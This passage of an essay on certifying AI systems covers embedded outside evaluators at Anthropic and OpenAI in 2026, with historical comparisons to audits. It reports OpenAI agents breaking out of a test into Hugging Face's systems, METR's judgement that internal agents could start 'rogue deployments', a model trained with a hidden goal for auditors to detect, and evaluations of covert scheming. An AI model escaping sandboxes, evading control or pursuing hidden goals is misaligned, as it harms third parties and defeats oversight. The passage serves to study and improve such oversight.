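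Publishing failures may damage trust in a certifier less than it fears. In the experiments by Jaffe and colleagues, reports of small errors did no clear harm to trust as long as the audit confirmed the winner. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) describe how some Florida counties go further, with a website that shows audit results beside images of the ballots so that visitors can check for themselves. An AI certifier can't always be as open, because attackers could use the exact wording that makes a model give dangerous help, and contracts with the developer may limit what it can release. It can usually still publish the number and kinds of failures it found. But a miscounted ballot rarely hurts anyone, so the public may be less tolerant of errors when an AI system misses heart attacks.

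### Criteria that the developer can rewrite

Election officials can't raise an audit's risk limit from 5 per cent to 30 after seeing the first few hundred ballots, because the audit's guarantee depends on a limit chosen in advance. AI developers, by contrast, have often written the criteria for their own systems and kept the power to change them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy linked safeguards to what a model could do. If a model became able to give serious help with biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic needed stronger protections against theft and misuse, and it pledged to pause if the protections weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

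To explain the change, Anthropic argued that tests were not yet good enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It replaced the pledge with public roadmaps of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and regular reports on the risks of its models.

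Some of this is persuasive. METR's difficulties show that capability thresholds are hard to measure, and a company that discovers its rule does harm should change it. The argument about competitors is less satisfying, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and made the pledge anyway. It announced the change openly, so critics could compare the old text with the new. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether the correction was sincere or just convenient, because the company that relaxed the rule was also the one bound by it.

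A certificate can lose much of its value when the policy it refers to changes. If auditors had found Anthropic compliant with its safety policy in January 2026 and again in March, the second finding would have confirmed less, because the policy had become weaker. A reader who saw only "compliant with its safety policy" on both dates would not know about the change.

Criteria need to change as people learn more. Requiring an outside body to approve any loosening would make it harder to move a threshold because a particular model was about to cross it. It would also help to apply looser criteria only to models that the developer hasn't started training, much as a new election rule applies to the next election.

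### Ritual or test

Audits that check companies against their own policies fit a pattern that Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and Power argued that much of it had become a ritual. Auditors rarely have the time or knowledge to judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. For example, they check whether a hospital has a procedure for reviewing mistakes, not whether its patients get better. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors want. The audits reassure people, and when a scandal shows that an audit missed something, people demand more audits.

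Some evidence on algorithms supports him. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found signs that people trust an algorithm's recommendations more when they see the government trying to explain them, regardless of the kind of explanation. If effort alone is reassuring, an audit with many meetings and a thick report could raise trust without checking much. But the voters surveyed by Jaffe and colleagues didn't become more confident just because an audit had taken place, so ritual doesn't always reassure people.

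An audit can be ceremonial and still be a real test. The election audit has dice, witnesses and a fixed order of events, but if the reported winner had actually lost, it would very probably have ended in a full hand count. An audit is a ritual to the extent that a bad system would get the same result as a good one.

A certifier's record gives some idea of what kind of audit it runs. A certifier that has never failed a developer may have had unusually good applicants, but it should be able to explain what would make a developer fail and what would happen next. The quality of the testing hardly matters if developers that fail can carry on as before.

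The best way to find out whether auditors can tell sound tools from unsound ones is to plant faults. A researcher could give the auditors twenty copies of the triage tool, ten of them altered to underrate older patients with vague symptoms, and see which ones they pass. The results would provide real estimates of the share of sound tools and the share of unsound ones that get a certificate, both of which were invented for the earlier example of a market for triage tools. If the two shares are about the same, a certificate is no evidence that a tool is sound, however many observers attended the audit.

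In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe training a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams, who didn't know what the goal was, to investigate the model. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. A test with a single planted goal can't show how often auditors would catch accidental faults, which may be harder to find. Still, a certifier could publish its own results from such a test, and outsiders could understand them without knowing anything about neural networks.

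## What outside evaluators may see and say inside AI companies

Anyone can watch election officials roll dice, but AI companies don't let the public read their training code or sit in on their meetings, so a few outsiders have to do this on everyone else's behalf and report what they find. Several companies let outsiders in during 2026, with access ranging from escorted visits to having a desk and a company laptop. The terms of access largely determine how much readers can learn from the reports.

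### Why a few witnesses can be enough

Scientists have depended on selected witnesses since the seventeenth century. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, describes how the chemist Robert Boyle persuaded people to believe in experiments they had never seen. Around 1660, Boyle used a new kind of pump to draw most of the air out of a glass globe with a barometer inside, and the mercury in the barometer sank as the air left. Air pumps were expensive and unreliable, and very few people owned one, so hardly anyone could repeat the experiment. Boyle therefore performed it in front of respected guests, including the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren, and printed their names. He pointed out that courts, too, would convict a murderer on the testimony of two witnesses but not one.

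Most of Boyle's readers hadn't been in the room for his experiments, so he wrote long reports that included engravings of the pump, gave the circumstances of each trial, and described trials that had failed. Shapin and Schaffer call this *virtual witnessing*, because a reader with enough detail can picture the experiment and judge it almost as if she had been there.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes doubted Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments. He thought the pump leaked, and he complained that the Royal Society's meetings weren't really public because its members decided who came in. An AI company that picks its own evaluators is open to the same complaint.

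Boyle's method suggests that a witness inside an AI company would need to see what matters, since a guest who may look at the globe but not the pump can't tell whether the pump leaks. She would also need to be free to report what she saw in enough detail for readers to judge it, and to tell them if the company removed anything from her report.

Letting evaluators mention redactions helps readers judge a report even when they can't see what was removed. In an invented example, evaluators examine ten companies and find a serious fault at four of them. Three of the four redact the fault, and two of the six sound companies redact harmless trade secrets. If the evaluators can't mention redactions, readers see nine clean reports and can't tell which three conceal a serious fault. If the evaluators can mention them, readers see four clean reports without redactions, all of them sound, and five with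 redactions. They still don't know what the companies removed, but they know which five reports to be wary of. Mentioning redactions no longer helps readers tell reports apart if every company redacts something, so evaluators also need to be able to say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

### The first visits

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, did much of this work in 2026 and showed early on that an invited outsider could publicly disagree with its host. On 8 May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the dangers of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks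 from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also relied substantially on non-public evidence; METR had received only some of it and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) followed on 19 May and covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, but could not have made them highly robust. METR thanked the companies for giving it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before.

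The August investigation had a harder subject and less time. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine its internal records of the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, and six in total after two more invitations. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which by their own account had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR was open about the limits and put the word "brief" in the report's title, as listed in METR's *Featured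 Research*. Still, access to the records was less useful than it sounds, because the researchers didn't have time to read them all themselves.

A pilot at OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to stress-test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the flaws they found.

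The public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected greater transparency in future. Readers of the summary therefore know that competent people looked closely and found flaws, but they can't tell how much OpenAI removed.

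### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest visit, to Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research, because a sharp acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them. It published its findings on 5 November.

The Swiss site uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposted a German translation of METR's account of its terms with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a large part of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public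 would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

So METR could say what was missing, which it could not do after the OpenAI pilot, but readers could check only part of the case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings that were disclosed. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI. It also reported that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

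That last figure shows why even poor evidence is useful when published. It came from informal polls and interviews, and METR itself had warned in May that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Readers who know where the number came from can discount it, which they couldn't do with evidence they hadn't seen.

This gap matters most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Readers can therefore see roughly how fast Anthropic was moving in the past year but not why METR expects the pace to hold.

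The same difficulty affects Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed this threshold. That would be an important warning, but outsiders are badly placed to confirm or dispute it.

There are still reasons to take METR's conclusions seriously. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and people are more believable when they report something that surprised them, although people who work on AI risk for a living are not indifferent to the answer. METR also published a finding unwelcome to Anthropic, which an evaluator under the company's control would probably have left out. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development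 amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### What Anthropic did about its pledge

The November report came from an arrangement that predated Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators, though readers could easily take it for the promise's first result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise in an essay on 12 September, a month after METR's staff had started work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described the acceleration study as separate from the embedded evaluators in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

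Reuters found that in difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks, and announced terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

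This is much better than the terms of the November report, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Only METR has these terms, however. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

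- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biology evaluator, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

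A report that Anthropic's external evaluators found no serious problem would therefore be informative if it came from METR, but much weaker evidence if it came from an evaluator in the lowest tier, because Anthropic could have declined to approve a less favourable report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared its arrangement to placing permanent examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argues that six researchers with employee-level access will spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. The Hugging Face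 investigation makes this worry plausible. More staff would help, and so would a narrow question. METR's acceleration study reached definite conclusions in 11 weeks partly because it concentrated on a few questions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it wanted outside testing to check its safety claims, guard against blind spots and "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay by pledging to match it and promising evaluators "employee-like access".

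On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines. It presented them as partly fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI. The terms differ a good deal from one evaluator to another. (A dash marks a term that is unclear.)

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
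|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study, of its monitoring, is planned | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
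| OpenAI approves evaluator's staff | — | — | Yes | — |
| Contact with employees | Those OpenAI has approved | — | Those OpenAI has approved | — |
| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
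| Publication | Two reports | — | A report on released models only | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's first study covers one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

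Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, so outsiders should also examine how the developer trained it, including the rewards, the intermediate versions and the response to warning signs. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo many of these records. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that access is limited to agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

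The rules on conversations are tighter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that her team ignored a warning sign in training. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. If it has approved her, Apollo still can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo itself set out these publication terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

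Apollo Research's right to explain such limits matters for its own standards as well as for readers. Apollo says in its general norms that it will not accept work that would misrepresent its research. A report missing half its evidence could do so unless Apollo can tell readers about the omission.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will see a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and transcripts of earlier training and tests. It can ask for more, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Such reporting is a good way to meet the condition that an evaluator can say what it was not shown, and other evaluators could easily adopt it.

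Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement lets it publish results only about released models. This restriction is more damaging than the redactions because the internal models may be the ones people most need to hear about. At Anthropic, METR traced much of the acceleration to unreleased models, and anyone who looked only at the public ones could have missed it. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but badly on its unreleased successor, the public will learn only the first result. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

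Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It could make the models safer, but the public should probably not count it as a fourth independent opinion.

### How far the terms fall short

Outside researchers had said what they wanted two months before OpenAI's announcement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions:

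1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control.
2. Companies admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies cannot retaliate for unflattering findings.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees who do comparable work.

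OpenAI does best on the second condition, because its four evaluators have different skills. It clearly fails to meet the fifth. The best evidence is a statement by Transluce, an evaluator that accepted the deal, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The third condition allows redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Transluce's agreement also lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly if that fails. This gives it a route to the board, but everyone who would hear the dispute belongs to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. On the fourth condition, the terms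 Transluce published include no protection against retaliation.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the letter on access and redactions. But it keeps the architecture of Anthropic's models off limits, while the letter makes exceptions to access only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which defines terms for evaluations like these. The letter cites METR's May report as an early example of its use, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Such documentation would let readers compare evaluations, but it would not broaden a narrow agreement, because an evaluator can document poor access as accurately as good access.

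Several people at Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. In November their organisation accepted terms that fell short of the letter. Transluce had a good reason to accept them despite the apparent inconsistency, because refusing would have left the public with no view of these tests, and it was open about the shortfall. But if each evaluator has a good reason to accept a weak agreement, companies may come to treat weak agreements as normal.

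Critics of the announcement focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues in the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate or set different terms for each of them.

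OpenAI replied that it was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under examination. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, that it had a process for providing statements about things they learned informally, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said there were no standards for embedded evaluations.

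Some of this is reasonable. A study of one training run doesn't need every Slack message, and a company may learn a lot from a six-week pilot before it grants more access. Norms are also unsettled. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, observes that disclosure practices vary because evaluators have different positions and interests. But the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and AEF-1 already existed, so OpenAI had both to work from. Nor did OpenAI need a new standard to interpret Altman's promise, because a company knows what access its own employees have. Mowshowitz seems right that people can welcome the agreements, which involve credible evaluators and useful questions, without accepting that they fulfil the pledge.

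### The dismissal of three researchers

A dispute at OpenAI had already made contact between its employees and outside evaluators more sensitive. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, all three had recently publicly expressed concern about the direction of AI or of the company.

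The researchers alleged that OpenAI had used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni also feared the company would use the affair as an excuse to cut ties with METR.

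OpenAI denied all of this. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter that outside assessors are important and promised details of its agreements within weeks.

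Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach it alleges, and Balesni's account of the exit call is uncorroborated. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule because he thought outsiders needed to know something. OpenAI did keep its promise to announce the agreements, and METR was among the four evaluators, so Balesni's fear about METR did not come true.

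The affair affects the evaluations regardless of who is right. Employees know which tests the company dropped and which warnings it argued about, and an evaluator can't ask for a document without knowing it exists. After three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information and outside contacts, a cautious employee will probably say less. Apollo's rules add to the problem because OpenAI will find out about any substantive conversation between Apollo and an employee who isn't on the approved list. Private staff interviews, which METR had proposed in October, would help. So would written rules about what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, which would protect OpenAI's secrets and give employees some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly.

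### What redaction protects and what it costs

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had redacted so much of METR's November report because the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing this trade-off.

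The commercial reason deserves some weight even from people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because companies admit evaluators voluntarily. A company that expected to lose its best ideas to competitors would keep evaluators out or show them less. Companies also worry that an evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a rival. The Forum's letter accepts intellectual property as a reason for redaction but calls for a time limit on the redaction process.

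The roadmap argument is stronger in one way, because it rests on the public's own interest. If METR is right that faster AI research is dangerous, explaining to every other developer how to achieve it could increase the danger METR was investigating. But the argument applies much better to methods than to results. A competitor could use a description of how Anthropic's systems improve its training, but would gain far less from a precise estimate of how fast the company is improving. Yet the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

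Both reasons also favour the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to be careful about what it revealed, whatever its concern for safety. OpenAI has agreed not to redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. This is a good rule, but readers can't easily verify that OpenAI follows it. Information about a dangerous flaw in training is likely to be both unfavourable and confidential, so a company could remove it and truthfully cite confidentiality.

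Redacting evidence also keeps readers from challenging how evaluators interpret it. METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it as they could the evidence in an ordinary scientific paper, so they can only decide how much to trust METR. Some trust is reasonable, because METR takes no payment for this work and has criticised Anthropic in print.

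Giving each redaction an expiry date would restore some of the information readers lose. A training method that gives one company an advantage this year may be common knowledge next year, and then neither reason for hiding it applies. METR could then publish the redacted passages, and readers could check whether its judgement had been sound. This would come too late to inform decisions about the current models, but it would help people judge how far to trust METR's next report.

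A second team of evaluators could help sooner. It would examine the same confidential evidence, write its conclusions before seeing METR's, and publish only whether it agreed and how confident it was, so competitors would learn almost nothing about Anthropic's methods. Boyle's circle settled a dispute in a similar way. In the early 1660s, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens reported that water with the air removed stayed up in a tube inside his pump, although by Boyle's account it should have fallen. The English suspected that Huygens' pump leaked. They accepted the result in 1663, after he came to London and they saw it happen in their own pump.

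## Who chooses and pays the certifier

Robert Boyle chose the witnesses to his experiments and did not have to invite sceptics back. Most certifiers depend on the people they examine far more than Boyle's witnesses depended on him, because the examined company chooses them, pays them and can replace them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market for outside audits that worked differently.

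### How a lenient certifier keeps its clients

Suppose the developer of the triage tool pays its certifier £50,000 a year, and the certifier expects to keep the work for ten years. (These figures are invented.) This year the tool misses slightly more urgent patients than the criteria allow, though it would pass if the doctors reclassified a few borderline cases as non-urgent. If the certifier fails the tool, the developer can hire a competitor, which would cost the certifier about £500,000 in future fees. If the certifier passes the tool, it has a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing £5 million in business. Passing the tool therefore has an expected cost of £250,000, compared with £500,000 for failing it.

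This can happen without a bribe, and the certifier may sincerely believe that the borderline cases were non-urgent. Other developers will also notice which certifiers are lenient. Reputation normally keeps sellers honest, but here the buyer is the developer, so a reputation for leniency attracts customers. A lenient certifier can also charge less, since it hardly needs to do the tests.

The example suggests two remedies: making the certifier's future income independent of its verdict, or making discovery much more likely. An experiment in India tried both at once.

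### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably didn't take the measurements.

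The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. (The pool held money raised for the study, so nobody tested a levy on the plants.)
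3. Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of airborne dust readings that fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

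| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just below the limit, where it shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the dust limit, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat measurements.

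Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more violations at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

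About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the experiment, reports this as a 28 per cent reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

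The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power unless pollution was many times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. An AI developer would be in the same position if nobody acted on a bad report.

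### Four changes tested as one

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the fixed fee from a central pool, the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

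The researchers argue that the parts work only in combination. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants chose their auditors, lenient ones would still win business, even with some checking. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests will be tempted to make up the results, whoever assigned the work.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the study, reports that the repeat measurements were still not being done in 2019, although the regulator's leaders had approved them in 2012. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms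 but kept their existing rules. The 80 per cent fall in false reports was therefore measured under a system that Gujarat had not fully put in place by 2019.

India has since made random assignment of environmental auditors a national requirement, under rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules bar auditors with a financial interest in the project and leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties, which seems to conflict with random assignment.

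### When the wrong companies want the certificate

Few people in Gujarat believed the old audits. Web users trusted TRUSTe more, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared about half a million popular sites to check whether TRUSTe deserved this trust.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board he sat on. Its software visited websites, gave each web form its own email address to count the junk mail that followed, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. The difference remained when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

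Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, in which an offer mainly attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with. For example, bad drivers have more reason than good ones to want generous car insurance. Similarly, a privacy seal makes a site look respectable, which helps a site that sends its visitors a lot of junk mail much more than it helps an honest shop with loyal customers.

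A careful certifier can turn unsuitable applicants away. TRUSTe, however, relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, and it earned a fee only when it certified a site. By one count, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 but had not required any site to make changes in response.

Adverse selection can make a certificate from a lax audit a sign that a tool is unsound. In the earlier triage example, half the tools on the market were sound, and a tool that passed the lax audit had a 54 per cent chance of being sound, assuming sound and unsound tools were equally likely to apply. If 5 per cent of sound tools and 20 per cent of unsound ones apply, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and a hospital would do better to pick a tool from the market at random. With the same applicants, a strict audit that passes only 10 per cent of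 unsound tools would still give a certified tool a 70 per cent chance of being sound.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Even if true, these claims don't show that the certified sites were better than the rest. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't necessarily forbid. Edelman accepts this but argues that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, much as the Swiss interviewees read more into the word "fair" than the auditors had checked. His figures also don't rule out that some sites behaved well until they had the seal and got worse afterwards.

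BBBOnLine, a rival seal, had tougher entry requirements and did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though these numbers are too small to be sure its sites were safer than average. But its checks were slow, applicants faced a backlog, and the programme eventually closed to new members. TRUSTe had over three times as many sites in the sample.

### PIP implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

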